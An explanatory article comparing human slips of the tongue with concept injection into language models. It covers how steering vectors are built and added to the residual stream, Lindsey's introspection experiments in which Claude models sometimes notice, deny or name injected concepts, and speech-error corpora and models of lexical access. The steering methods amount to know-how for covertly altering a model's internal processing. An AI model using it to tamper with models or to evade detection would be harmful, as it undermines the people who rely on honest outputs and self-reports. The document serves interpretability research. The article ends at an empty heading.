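# Slips of the tongue and steering vectors: when an injected concept takes over a model's answer and when the model notices

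## Slips of the tongue and steering vectors: the background

A speech error, or slip of the tongue, is an unintended departure from what a speaker meant to say. For example, someone recognizes a cat and means to say "cat", but says "dog". The sentence is usually otherwise fine, with one noun in place of another. Sometimes the speaker corrects the error, and sometimes the conversation continues without a correction.

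Researchers can produce something that looks similar in a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to explain how to calculate a probability. While it answered, they added to its internal activity a pattern that stands for positions of the human body. The model explained the calculation in terms of standing, sitting and lying. Then, with the pattern still in place, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went back to probability. This recovery was unusual. Smaller models explaining how to organise a closet, with a pattern for "culinary terms" added, typically stayed on the wrong topic to the end.

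In both slips of the tongue and steering experiments, a competing word or concept replaces the expected words, and the speaker or model may or may not notice. Psychologists and linguists have studied slips for more than a century and have detailed theories of which words intrude and how speakers catch them. Experiments that inject concepts into language models are only a few years old.

### From a meaning to a word

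The target is the word the speaker meant to say, and the intruder is the word that competes with it. The error is a related substitution when the two are close in meaning, as with "dog" for "cat" or "knee" for "elbow" (an example from *Word Production*, a review of research on speaking). It is an unrelated intrusion when they have no link in meaning, as if someone said "invoice" for "cat".

In 1895 Rudolf Meringer and Karl Mayer published the first large collection of slips. They distinguished three sources of intruding material: another part of the same sentence, another way of wording the same thought, and a different thought altogether. A later theoretical paper, *Speech errors*, calls slips of the third kind "competing plan errors". These are the closest human parallel to the body-positions case, because the intruding material there had nothing to do with the question about probability.

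Lexical access is the process by which a speaker gets from a meaning to a word and its sounds. A fluent adult does this two or three times a second, choosing from at least fifty thousand words, and makes a mistake no more than once or twice in a thousand words. Speakers can't easily observe this process in themselves, and Levelt (1993) remarked that without introspection, researchers have to depend on theoretical inventiveness.

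Most theories split lexical access into two steps. First the speaker chooses a word. The features of the meaning (furry, four legs, lives in the house) activate "cat", but they also partly activate "dog" and "rat", which share some of those features, and the words compete until one is selected. At this point the speaker has a word with a meaning and a grammatical role but no sounds. In the second step the speaker retrieves the sounds and puts them in order. When a word is on the tip of the tongue, the first step seems to have succeeded and the second to have stalled.

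The two steps produce different errors. A speaker who says "dog" for "cat" has chosen the wrong word, while one who says "lork yibrary" for "York library", another example from *Word Production*, has put the sounds in the wrong order. The comparison with language models mostly concerns errors of choice, because the pattern that an experimenter adds to a model stands for a concept and has no pronunciation.

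### From a prompt to the next token

A transformer, the current type of language model, splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most later work uses the description of this process in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result back to them. The running list at each token position is called the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting numbers and everything the earlier layers have added.

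The residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, and can hold tens of thousands in large models. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, while the rest of the layer works on one position at a time. Layers can pass results to each other only through the residual stream, which is why *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared communication channel.

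Injection is possible because the stream is additive and persistent. An experimenter can add to it the same way a layer does, and, as Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it.

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. It then draws the next token from the resulting distribution. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains the procedure in full. If the logit for "cat" is 5 and the logit for "dog" is 3, "cat" is *e*² times, or about 7.4 times, as likely as "dog". Adding 3 to the logit for "dog" makes "dog" about 2.7 times as likely as "cat". A modest change to one logit can therefore change which word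 is most likely, and the text will still read as normal English. The new token also becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so one intruding word makes related words more likely after it.

### How to make a concept vector and inject it

A steering vector is a direction in the residual stream that represents a concept. The experimenter adds it during a run to push the model towards that concept. There are several methods for making one, and much of the recent work is based on the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models that first appeared in October 2025.

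To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply begins. He did the same for 100 other words, among them "desks", "gondolas", "laughter" and "justice", and took the average. The vector is the difference:

v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about *w*") over the 100 other words *w*

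Here h is the list of numbers at that layer and position. The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common, such as the fact that someone has asked a question and an answer should follow. What remains should be specific to bread. Lindsey made 50 vectors this way for his main experiments.

The recording comes from the moment when the model is about to talk about bread. The vector may therefore resemble a plan to speak about the concept as well as the concept itself, as Lindsey notes about one of his experiments. If so, it is closer to a competing speech plan in Meringer and Mayer's sense than the word "concept" suggests.

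Injection is then a single addition:

h' = h + αv

The experimenter multiplies the vector v by the injection strength α and adds the result to the old list h to get the new list h'. This requires choosing v, α, a layer, and a set of positions.

The injection layer determines how much computation remains after the vector is added. Lindsey got the most reports of injected concepts from Claude Opus 4.1 when injecting about two thirds of the way through the model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which applied the same method to openly available models, used layer 37 of 62 in Google's Gemma3-27B. McKenzie and colleagues injected earlier, at about 41% of the depth of Llama-3.3-70B, and they suspect that an early injection gives later layers more opportunity to correct the disturbance. They say they chose this layer because the results there were better, which could bias their findings.

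Position means the tokens at which the vector is added. Lindsey began injecting just before the question about injected thoughts and continued through the whole reply. McKenzie and colleagues injected at every token the model generated. In speech, an intruding item usually competes for one slot in one sentence, whereas in these experiments the injected concept competes at every token of the reply, including those in which the model might be trying to correct itself.

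Strength is the setting with the most visible effect. Low strength does almost nothing, and high strength makes the output repetitive or garbled. The interesting behaviour occurs in between, in a range that varies by concept. Lindsey had most success at strengths of 2 and 4, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses 4, but these numbers don't transfer between models, because the effect of α depends on the length of v and on how large the numbers in the stream already are. McKenzie and colleagues therefore calibrated each direction separately, looking for the strength at which a judge model gave the first attempt at an answer an average score of 30 out of 100.

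Their directions came instead from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a model's activity as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary of directions. An entry, called a latent, often corresponds to a recognisable topic, such as body positions, and an experimenter can use its direction as v.

*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), by Subramani, Suresh and Peters, used the term "steering vector" for a vector found by optimisation. For each target sentence, they used an optimiser to find a vector that made an otherwise unchanged GPT-2 produce that sentence. In *Activation Addition* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues replaced the search with a subtraction. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and used the difference between the activations as the vector.

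In their best-known example, GPT-2-XL continued the opening "I went up to my friend and said". Without the wedding vector, the model had the narrator say they couldn't help the friend, but with the vector it wrote "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season". When the vector was added at the most effective layer, more than 90% of continuations contained wedding-related words, compared with roughly 2% without it. Lindsey's "concept injection" is the same technique, but he also asked the model whether it noticed anything.

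### Takeover and detection

The wedding example also shows how the vocabulary of slips applies to models. The target is the answer the model gives to the same prompt without the injection, and the intruder is the injected concept. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has an intention to depart from. It is a little looser than the definition for speakers because a model that samples its tokens can answer the same prompt in many ways. Its target is therefore often a range of answers rather than a single word.

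Takeover occurs when a coherent answer is about the intruder instead of the target. Garbled text doesn't count, even if the concept appears in it often. Detection is a sign that the speaker noticed the error or the model noticed the injection, whether or not a correction follows. For a model, the sign must appear in its output, and it doesn't imply that the model experiences anything.

Lindsey's transcripts show that an injected concept can take over a model's answer without the model detecting it. When he injected "vegetables" strongly, the model did not answer the question about injected thoughts and wrote instead that fruits and vegetables are good for it. With "constellations", at a moderate strength, the model first reported an injected thought and then named it correctly. With "ocean", it wrote "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept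 appeared in the same reply that denied it. With "amphitheaters", injected at a later layer, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote "amphitheaters" where some other word belonged, remarked that this was odd, and reversed its answer. This last case looks much like a speaker who hears the wrong word come out and stops.

Whether an injected concept takes over the model's answer and whether the model detects it need separate explanations.

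Research on speech has answers to the corresponding questions about people, or at least well-developed theories, and each theory yields a prediction about models. If an intruder wins more easily when it shares features with the target, then an injected concept that lies close to the model's own answer should take over at a lower strength than a remote one. If speakers catch errors by comparing what they said with what they meant, "dog" for "cat" gives them less of a mismatch to find than "invoice" for "cat", and a model that makes a similar comparison should miss close concepts more often. (Whether speakers really do miss related substitutions more often is an open empirical question, so this second prediction starts from weaker ground.)

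These predictions don't require models and speakers to share a mechanism, and there are good reasons not to assume they do. A slip arises inside the speaker, so a researcher has to infer the intruder's origin afterwards. In an injection experiment, the researcher chooses the intruder, knows its exact strength, and can run the same prompt again without it. Speakers also have a lifetime of practice at catching slips, whereas Lindsey points out that models are never exposed to concept injection in training, so any ability to detect it must have developed for some other purpose. A prediction that holds for models would show that the two systems behave alike in that respect, perhaps for quite different reasons. A failed prediction would count against the analogy but not against the theory of speech behind it.

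## What recorded slips show about which words replace which

The expectation that a close word intrudes more easily than a remote one comes from collections of slips. Collectors used different methods, which matters because a slip that nobody notices is never recorded.

### The collections

Meringer wrote down slips as he heard them, and when one puzzled him, he could ask the speaker what else they had been thinking about. Victoria Fromkin also collected slips from conversation, and in 1971 she used them to argue that units from linguistic theory, such as the syllable, play a real part in speaking. In *The Analysis of Sentence Production* (1975), Garrett, who was at MIT, used about 3,400 errors that he and Stefanie Shattuck-Hufnagel had gathered, mostly over three and a half years. They wrote down only as much of each sentence as they could without straining their friendships. Many of the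 errors were Garrett's own or those of his closest colleagues, and he warned against reading much into how often each type occurred.

Nobody counted the words spoken without a slip, so these collections can't give an error rate. To get one, Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues, in *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation*, searched printed transcripts of conversations between educated British adults. They used 34 texts, each with 5,000 words from people who didn't know they were being recorded. One researcher read each text and marked every possible slip. Three or four of the researchers then met and threw out anything with another plausible explanation, such as a change of plan in mid-sentence, which left 191 slips. They had no access to the tapes and couldn't ask the speakers what they had meant, and they call their count conservative.

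Most entries in the Simon Fraser University database come from audio recordings (Alderete, 2025, *Simon Fraser University Speech Error Database*). Fourteen trained collectors found 8,949 errors in about 360 hours of unscripted podcasts, where they could replay anything doubtful. The database also contains 1,112 errors that the team noted in live conversation before it switched to recordings.

Whole-word substitutions make up 50 of the 191 London-Lund slips (26%) and 1,847 of roughly 10,000 in the Simon Fraser database (about 18%). Part of the gap probably comes from sound errors, which account for half of the Simon Fraser database but only 55 of the London-Lund slips (29%). The London-Lund transcribers worked mostly in ordinary spelling and may have corrected some sound errors.

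### What kind of word gets in

Alderete, Baese-Berk and colleagues (2023), in *A New Corpus of Lexical Substitution and Word Blend Errors*, started from the 1,847 Simon Fraser substitutions. They excluded function words, such as pronouns and prepositions, and errors that were another form of the target, which left 1,094 nouns, verbs and adjectives. Two trained students classified how each error related in meaning to its target. They agreed on 69% of their first choices, so Alderete reviewed all the errors as a third judge.

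The researchers counted two one-syllable words as similar in sound if they shared two sounds in the same order, and they required three for longer words. This rule accepts "oral" for "oil", but also "friend" for "phone".

Garnham and colleagues gave each London-Lund error a single label, so their list has no separate class for words related in both meaning and sound. The right-hand column comes from a count of their labels.

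| Relation of intruder to target | Simon Fraser (nouns, verbs, adjectives) | London-Lund (all words) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning only | 593 (54%) | 15 |
| Sound only | 176 (16%) | 8 |
| Both | 57 (5%) | no such label |
| Neither | 268 (24%) | 4 with no relation given |
| One pronoun for another | left out | 12 |
| One preposition for another | left out | 11 |
| Total | 1,094 | 50 |

Meaning-related substitutions outnumber sound-related ones by about two to one in London-Lund and by more than three to one in the Simon Fraser data. The rule for counting words as similar in sound is loose, so some of the 176 matches are probably coincidences. The number of errors similar in both meaning and sound, 57, is well above what chance would produce.

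Including the mixed errors, 650 of the Simon Fraser substitutions are related in meaning to the target. In the largest group, with 245, the two words belong to the same category, such as "dinner" for "lunch". Another 205 are thematic, which means the two words belong to the same situation but different categories, like "waiter" and "menu". The rest are 83 synonyms or near-synonyms ("home" for "house", "dedicated" for "devoted"), 71 words broader or narrower than the target ("plants" for "flowers") and 46 opposites.

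Unrelated words are the largest single class of intruders, at a quarter of the total, and synonyms, which share the most meaning with the target, are only a third as common as category-mates. Alderete and colleagues suggest that both results reflect how many words of each kind are available. A word has few synonyms and many category-mates, and almost all other words are unrelated to it. Closeness in meaning still makes a word much more likely to intrude. If a speaker knows 50,000 words and 100 of them are related in meaning to the target, a word picked at random would be related in one error out of 500. In the database, the intruder is related in 59% of errors.

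### How the sentence fits around the intruder

The word a speaker says by mistake is nearly always the same part of speech as the word they intended. In the Simon Fraser data this holds for 92.6% of the 1,094 substitutions. Garrett found the same tendency when two words in a sentence swap places, as in "although murder is a form of suicide". The swapped words share a part of speech in 85% of cases, compared with 39% when two words swap only sounds, according to figures that *Speech errors* takes from his later work. The 39% roughly shows how often nearby words match when grammar plays no role, so coincidence can't explain the 85%. The usual explanation is that the speaker builds a frame for the sentence, with slots for particular kinds of word, and only nouns can fill a noun slot.

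The rest of the sentence then adjusts to the error, which linguists call accommodation. Someone who says "apple" instead of "banana" will normally change "a" to "an" as well. Endings adjust too. One speaker in Fromkin's collection meant "tab stops" and said "tap stobs". The plural ending has an "s" sound in "stops", but the speaker pronounced it "z", as English requires after a "b". The ending must have got its pronunciation after the "p" and "b" had changed places. Another speaker said "Rosa always date shrunks" for "dated shrinks". The past tense had moved to the noun "shrink" and taken the verb's irregular form.

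Accommodation sometimes fails. Garrett reported occasional errors like "eated", in which a regular ending is attached to a word that has an irregular form. In the Simon Fraser data, 16 of the 83 synonym errors broke a rule about which words go together, as in "a few percentage" for "a small percentage". But most substitutions leave the sentence grammatical, so grammar does little to help the speaker or listener notice them.

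### Intruders from outside the sentence

In most of these slips, the wrong word probably came to mind because the speaker was looking for a word with a similar meaning. An injected concept, by contrast, comes from outside and need not be related to the answer. Words from outside can also intrude on speech in this way.

Harley (1990), in *Environmental contamination of normal speech*, studied slips in which something from the speaker's surroundings intruded. It could be the name of an object the speaker was looking at, a word the speaker was reading, a piece of overheard speech, or a property of something nearby. Someone who looks at a kettle while asking for the salt might say "pass me the kettle". The kettle is not part of the intended message, but it is active in the speaker's mind.

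Harley found that similarity in sound played a smaller part in these slips than in other types, while similarity in meaning still helped to some degree. Speakers were more likely to replace the target with the intruder when both belonged to the same word class, and more likely to blend the two words when they didn't.

He proposed that the contamination happens at a high level of processing but is inserted relatively late. This seems to mean that the kettle competes as a concept or a word rather than as a string of sounds, and that it enters when much of the sentence is already in place. Lindsey did something fairly similar when he added a concept vector two thirds of the way through a model, although his injections lasted for the whole reply, while a glance at a kettle lasts only a moment.

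A related meaning may help a word intrude less than recorded slips suggest. People at a dinner table talk about food and are also surrounded by it, so the name of an object in view will often be related to the target word even if being related doesn't help it intrude. Separating coincidence from a real effect would require knowing which other objects were in the room but whose names didn't intrude. In an injection experiment, the researcher can avoid this problem by picking concepts at random.

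A private thought can intrude in the same way as an object. *Speech errors* retells two of Meringer and Mayer's cases. In one, a man was describing events that he privately considered "Schweinereien" (disgusting things, literally "piggish"). He tried to put it mildly and say that certain facts had come "zum Vorschein" (to light), but he said "Vorschwein". He confirmed that he had been thinking of the other word. In the second case, Meringer asked a man about his sick horse. The man began "das draut", corrected it to "dauert", and said that it might last another month. When Meringer asked where the "r" after the "d" had come from, the man said he had also been thinking "das ist eine traurige Geschichte" (that is a sad story).

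Both slips are blends of words that sound alike, which seems to conflict with Harley's finding that sound matters less for outside material. Two anecdotes can't settle this, and Meringer's method may have favoured such cases. He learned of the horse owner's thought only because it left a stray consonant. If it had replaced one sensible word with another, he might not have asked about it.

An outside word can influence what someone says without causing an error. Bock (1996), in *Language production*, discusses an experiment by Higgins, Bargh and Lombardi in which students read about a man who had few contacts with people and felt no need to rely on anyone. Students who had earlier come across the word "aloof" or "independent" were more likely to describe him with that word. The experimenters concluded that the words had changed the students' view of the man. Bock points out that the students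 may instead have used a recently activated word that fit the description well enough. If she is right, the earlier word determined which word they used, but neither they nor anyone listening would have called it a slip.

Freud thought that the most revealing slips came from thoughts the speaker didn't know about. A woman said that the members of a family all had "Geiz" (greed) when she meant "Geist" (cleverness), and Freud traced this to shame about her father's greed. The psychologist Ellis later found that 51 of the 85 slips from spontaneous speech in Freud's collection were word substitutions. In almost all of these, the intruding word resembled the intended one in meaning, sound or both, as in other collections. "Geiz" sounds like "Geist", so the slip can be explained without a hidden motive. A hidden thought could still have made her more likely to confuse the two words, but nobody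 can check a thought that the speaker denies having.

People who collect slips from podcasts can't see what the speaker is looking at or ask what else the speaker was thinking about. The Simon Fraser team searched for sources only in the ten words before and after each error. After Alderete and colleagues removed the errors with a source in that window and those that sounded similar to the target, 671 substitutions remained, and 167 of them (25%) had no link in meaning to the target. Some of these 167 may well be intrusions from the speaker's surroundings or other thoughts. Any intrusions that happened to be related in meaning to the target would be counted as related substitutions and go unrecognised.

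### The slips that listeners miss

Garrett noticed that he rarely heard vowel errors unless two vowels had changed places, and that Shattuck-Hufnagel heard errors differently. Word substitutions can also be hard to notice when the sentence still makes sense. Listeners will notice "invoice" said for "cat", but if a speaker says "home" for "house", nothing in the sentence reveals the intended word. Listeners who miss such errors don't record them, so the errors look rarer in the corpus than they are.

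The rates suggest that collectors miss many slips. Garrett and Shattuck-Hufnagel's total averages fewer than three errors a day. The London-Lund transcripts yielded about one slip in 900 words, or one every six to seven and a half minutes at a rough speaking rate of 120 to 150 words a minute. The Simon Fraser collectors, who could replay recordings, found one every 2.43 minutes, and Alderete cites an estimate that speakers actually make at least one every 48.5 seconds. By that estimate, even trained listeners with recordings catch about one slip in three, and an hour of talk contains more than 70. The rate for slips of all kinds would then be eight to ten per thousand words, several times the one or two that textbooks usually give.

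Live listening also affects which errors are collected. Exchanges, in which two words or sounds swap places, are easy to hear. They make up 0.57% of the Simon Fraser errors from recordings but 1.2% of the whole database, which implies that they are about 6% of the errors the team noted live. *Investigating Perceptual Biases, Data Reliability, and Data Discovery* (2018) compared eight collectors, who found different errors in the same recordings but similar frequencies of error patterns. This suggests that differences between listeners don't distort the frequencies much, but it doesn't rule out a bias that all listeners share, which could easily include a tendency to overlook near-synonyms.

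Alderete and colleagues considered this possibility and doubt that the distortion is large. They reason that a slip is obvious to listeners when the speaker corrects it. If collectors had missed many uncorrected synonym errors, the synonym errors they did collect would have a higher correction rate than other substitutions. Speakers corrected 80% of the collected synonym errors, the same rate as for substitutions overall.

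The argument works only if speakers actually correct synonym errors as often as other errors. Suppose they correct 50 out of 100 synonym errors, and collectors notice all 50 corrected errors but only a quarter of the other 50. The corpus then contains 50 corrected errors and about 12 uncorrected ones, a correction rate of 80%. If speakers correct 80 out of 100 unrelated intrusions and collectors notice all 100, the rate in the corpus is also 80%. Rates in the corpus can therefore be equal even if speakers miss many more of their synonym errors, provided that listeners miss them too. Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025), in *SPACER*, built a dataset that pairs speakers' corrections with listeners' corrections of natural slips, and such data could help to separate what speakers miss from what listeners miss.

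### Which injected concepts should fit in smoothly

Judging by the corpora, an injected concept should fit best when it belongs to the same category as the target, as "dog" does with "cat", and it should then leave most of the sentence unchanged. Concepts from the same situation as the target should also fit well. The counts don't show whether a near-synonym should fit even better, because speakers have so few opportunities to make that error. An experimenter can equalise the opportunities by injecting one concept of each kind against the same target.

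The part-of-speech rule suggests that the grammar of the answer should survive. A steering vector is less restricted by this rule than a single intruding noun such as "kettle", because a model can express the concept of bread through "bake" or "crusty" as well as through the noun. When a concept has no suitable word for the open slot, such as "justice" where the answer has to be a number, Harley's blends suggest that mixtures should be more common than clean replacements. The explanation of probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment looks like such a mixture. Similarity in sound should matter little, because the vector represents a concept.

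Accommodation can show how early the injected concept affects the answer, because a model has to write "a" or "an" before it writes the noun. If the target is "a banana" and the steered model writes "an apple", the injection was already affecting the choice of article, one token before the noun. If it writes "a apple", the injection probably changed the answer only at the noun itself.

Researchers who count takeovers could repeat the slip collectors' mistake. A judge looking for off-topic answers to questions about pets will catch "invoice" but miss "dog", because "dog" is often a good answer. It is safer to run the same prompt many times with and without the injection and compare how often the injected concept appears.

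## How the wrong word wins in theories of speaking

A collection of slips records only the times when a speaker said the wrong word. It can't show how close the speaker came to saying "dog" on the many occasions when they correctly said "cat", or how much of a boost "table" would have needed to replace it. Computer models of speaking quantify both, and psychologists have tested the ideas behind these models with a laboratory task in which a printed word competes with the name of a picture.

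### Features, words and sounds

Most computer models of slips are based on a theory that the psychologist Gary Dell published in 1986. *Lexical Access in Aphasic and Nonaphasic Speakers* (Dell and colleagues, 1997) fitted a version of it to the errors people make when they name pictures, including some people with aphasia, a language impairment that follows brain damage. The model is a network with one layer of units for features of meaning, one for words, and one for sounds. The unit for the word "cat" has links to the features of a cat and to the word's three sounds. Each unit has an activation, a number that rises and falls, and every link carries activation in both directions.

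To simulate someone naming a picture of a cat, the program sets the features of "cat" to a fixed starting level and lets activation spread for eight time steps. It then selects the most active word of the required part of speech, so the rule that nouns replace nouns is built in. The selected word gets a new jolt of activation, and after eight more steps the program selects the most active sounds. These two stages correspond to the two steps of lexical access.

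At each step, the program updates every unit with the same rule:

A(j,t) = A(j,t−1)(1−q) + Σ p·A(i,t−1) + noise

A(j,t) is the activation of unit j at step t. The unit keeps a fraction 1−q of its previous activation, where q is the decay rate. Each neighbouring unit i adds its own activation multiplied by p, the strength of the link. The noise averages zero. According to *Maintenance Versus Transmission Deficits* (Martin and Dell, 2019), its spread grows with the unit's activation, although even an inactive unit gets a little noise. For a speaker without aphasia, p is 0.04 and q is 0.6, so decay removes 60% of a unit's activation at every step.

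Ruml, Caramazza and colleagues (2003) describe Dell and colleagues' network in *Interactivity and Continuity in Normal and Aphasic Language Production*. It has only six words, one of which is always the target. Each word has ten features, and two words related in meaning share three of them.

### Cat, dog and table

A still smaller network, containing only "cat", "dog" and "table", shows why related words come close to winning. "Cat" and "dog" share three of their ten features, and "table" shares none with either. This example leaves out the sounds and the noise for now, and each feature of "cat" starts at 10.

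After one step, "cat" has received 4% of the total activation of its ten features, which is 0.04 × 100 = 4. "Dog" has received activation only from the three shared features, so it has 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, and "table" has received none. In the second step, "cat" keeps 40% of its 4, which is 1.6. Its features have decayed to 4 each and add 0.04 × 40 = 1.6, for a total of 3.2. Later steps work the same way.

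| Time step | cat | dog | table | dog as a share of cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.20 | 0 | 30% |
| 2 | 3.20 | 0.96 | 0 | 30% |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.37 | 0 | 32% |
| 8 | 0.097 | 0.041 | 0 | 42% |

Both words fade, but "dog" fades more slowly. Because links run in both directions, "dog" has also activated the seven features it doesn't share with "cat", and these now send activation back to it. Without this feedback, the activation of "dog" would have stayed at 30% of that of "cat".

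At step 8, "cat" leads "dog" by 0.056 and "table" by 0.097, so either word can win only if noise closes the gap. Suppose the noise at the last step shifts each word by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02. "Dog" then beats "cat" in about 2.4% of attempts and "table" beats it in about 0.03%, one eightieth as often. The difference is this large, even though the gap for "table" is less than twice as wide, because large random shifts are much rarer than moderate ones.

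Noise of a constant size would cause frequent errors in a full vocabulary. If 50,000 inactive words all fluctuated as much as "table" does here, one of them would beat "cat" more than a quarter of the time. Dell's model reduces this problem by giving inactive words less noise than active ones, but a six-word network is too small to test whether that is enough.

With the standard settings, the full model names the picture correctly 97% of the time. It produces a word related only in meaning, such as "dog", 2% of the time, a word related in both meaning and sound, such as "rat", 1% of the time, and practically no unrelated words. Dell and colleagues, as reported by Ruml and colleagues, estimated that a speaker whose word retrieval had broken down completely, and who put sounds together at random, would produce unrelated words in about 10% of responses and words related only in meaning in just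 1%. Unrelated words therefore have about ten times as many opportunities to occur as words related only in meaning, but in the intact model the features that related words share with the target more than make up for this.

"Rat" gets extra activation because "cat" activates its own sounds before the program has selected a word, and two of those sounds then activate "rat". This would explain why slips that resemble the intended word in both meaning and sound occur more often than chance predicts.

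Support for the model comes largely from people with aphasia. Martin and Dell asked 39 of them to name pictures one or five seconds after each picture disappeared. Among the 27 whose scores left enough room for change, three did significantly better after the longer wait and three did significantly worse; chance alone would produce one or two such cases. The researchers reproduced the improvements by weakening the model's links, so that activation took longer to arrive, and the declines by speeding up decay. Because they found these settings by trial and error, the results show that the model can produce both patterns, but not that these people's brains work this way.

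Ruml and colleagues tested several versions of the model on 50 Italian speakers with aphasia and found that each missed important features of the data. A version without feedback fitted as well as the one with it. In an earlier comment, *An evaluation of a computational model of lexical access*, Ruml and Caramazza had found that the 1997 model fitted its own data poorly. These criticisms mostly concern feedback and the effects of brain damage. Even without feedback, "dog" would still be ahead of "table" because of the shared features.

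### How much outside help an intruder needs

Recent speech and the speaker's surroundings, as well as noise, can raise the activation of the wrong word. Speakers tend to reuse words they have just heard, even when the choice of word makes no difference to the meaning, and Levelt attributes this to temporary extra activation of the word. An object in view, like Harley's kettle, could also add activation. In the small network, how much extra activation each intruder would need to win depends on where the activation enters.

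| Where the outside activation enters | "Dog" needs more than | "Table" needs more than |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself, at step 8 | 0.056 | 0.097 |
| Only the features that "cat" lacks, at the start | 70 | 105 |
| All ten features of the intruder, at the start | 100 | 105 |

The amounts in the second and third rows are totals over all the features that receive activation. (They are much larger than those in the first row because activation that enters at the start has eight steps in which to decay.)

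If the outside activation goes directly to the word, "dog" needs little more than half as much as "table". If it goes to the seven features that "dog" doesn't share with "cat", "dog" needs two thirds as much as "table". But activation for the whole concept of a dog also reaches the three shared features, which support both words equally, so "dog" loses nearly all the advantage of being related to "cat". This remains true if the two words share more features, because "dog" then starts closer to "cat" but more of the outside activation goes to features that support both.

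### Selection as a share of the total

Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, proposed a different account and implemented it in a computer model called WEAVER++. In this model a concept is a single unit rather than a bundle of features, and activation passes from the concept of a cat to the concept of a dog through a link between them. Selection also works differently. Dell's program waits a fixed number of steps and takes the most active word. In WEAVER++, the target can be selected at any moment, with a probability equal to its share of the total activation:

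chance of selecting the target now = A(target) / sum of A over all competing words

Suppose a speaker sees a cat, which gives "cat" an activation of 10, and hears "table", which gives "table" an activation of 5. The chance of selecting "cat" at each moment is 10/15, or 67%, and the average wait is 1.5 moments. If the speaker hears "dog" instead, "dog" gets the same 5 from hearing the word and perhaps another 3 from the picture of the cat. The chance of selecting "cat" at each moment then falls to 10/18, or 56%, and the speaker still says "cat", but after an average wait of 1.8 moments.

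This example counts only the target and the word the speaker hears. If the picture activated "dog" in both cases and "dog" always counted as a competitor, both totals would be 18 and the difference in waiting time would disappear. So the prediction that related words cause more delay depends on which words the modeller allows to compete.

WEAVER++ also checks that a word belongs to the concept the speaker set out to express, so a strong rival slows the target down but replaces it only if the check fails. By contrast, *Early and Late Effects of Semantic Distractors on Electroencephalographic Responses* (Krott, Medaglia and Porcaro, 2019) explains that in models like Dell's, only the target's own activation affects how quickly the speaker produces it, and a rival that becomes more active than the target produces an error.

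The two models also differ in how they treat sounds. In WEAVER++ only the selected word activates its sounds, so sounds can't influence which word is selected, and the surplus of errors like "rat" for "cat" needs another explanation, such as a monitor that misses them. Mascelloni, McMahon and colleagues report evidence in *Mediated phonological–semantic priming in spoken word production* that activation passes to the sounds before selection is complete, which favours Dell's model on this point.

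### Naming a picture with a word printed across it

In the picture-word interference task, a participant names a picture while trying to ignore a distractor word printed across it. As in an injection experiment, the experimenter chooses the intruding word or concept and has a control condition, which in this task is the same picture with a different word.

People take longer to name a picture when the distractor word is from the same category. They name a bear more slowly when the distractor is "whale" than when it is "house". The difference is typically a few hundredths of a second, and researchers have found it many times. For years they took it as the main evidence that words compete for selection, because both the printed word and the picture activate a related distractor, which should make it a stronger competitor.

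If that is right, a closer distractor should cause a longer delay, but experiments have produced conflicting results. Vigliocco and colleagues measured closeness by the features people listed for each word, and found that the delay grew as the distractor got closer. Mahon and colleagues (2007) found the opposite. For example, people took longer to name a horse when the distractor was "whale" than when it was "zebra". Hutson and Damian (2014), in *Semantic gradients in picture-word interference tasks*, repeated both studies with nearly the same pictures and words.

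| Experiment | Naming time with an unrelated distractor | Extra time with a related distractor, from most distant to closest |
|---|---|---|
| Vigliocco and colleagues | 642 ms | 6, 15, 29 ms |
| Repeat by Hutson and Damian | 803 ms | 43, 40, 45 ms |
| Mahon and colleagues, first run | 728 ms | 37, −4 ms |
| Mahon and colleagues, second run | 709 ms | 37, 17 ms |
| Repeat by Hutson and Damian | 708 ms | 19, 23 ms |

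In both repeats, related distractors slowed naming, but how closely related they were made almost no difference. To test whether closeness mattered, Hutson and Damian calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. By their convention, a value of one third or less is substantial evidence for no effect. The repeat of Mahon's experiment gave 0.13, but the repeat of Vigliocco's gave 0.37 and 0.77, which are inconclusive. The repeat of Vigliocco's experiment also changed the timing. Vigliocco and colleagues showed the word 150 milliseconds before the picture, while Hutson and Damian showed both together. So there is good evidence that related distractors slow naming, but not that more closely related ones slow it more.

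The kind of relation makes a clearer difference. Distractors from the same situation as the picture but a different category, such as "cheese" for a picture of a mouse, tend to speed up naming if they have any effect. Oppenheim and Nozari (2024) found a similar split in a task where people name pictures in groups. Words from the same category interfered with each other, but thematically linked words did not. This is surprising, because thematic errors like "waiter" for "menu" are nearly as common in the Simon Fraser database as errors within a category. Oppenheim and Nozari suggest that thematic features depend more on a supporting context, such as a conversation about a restaurant. A single drawing lacks that context, which may explain why thematic words intrude in conversation but don't delay naming in the laboratory.

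### Hesitations instead of errors

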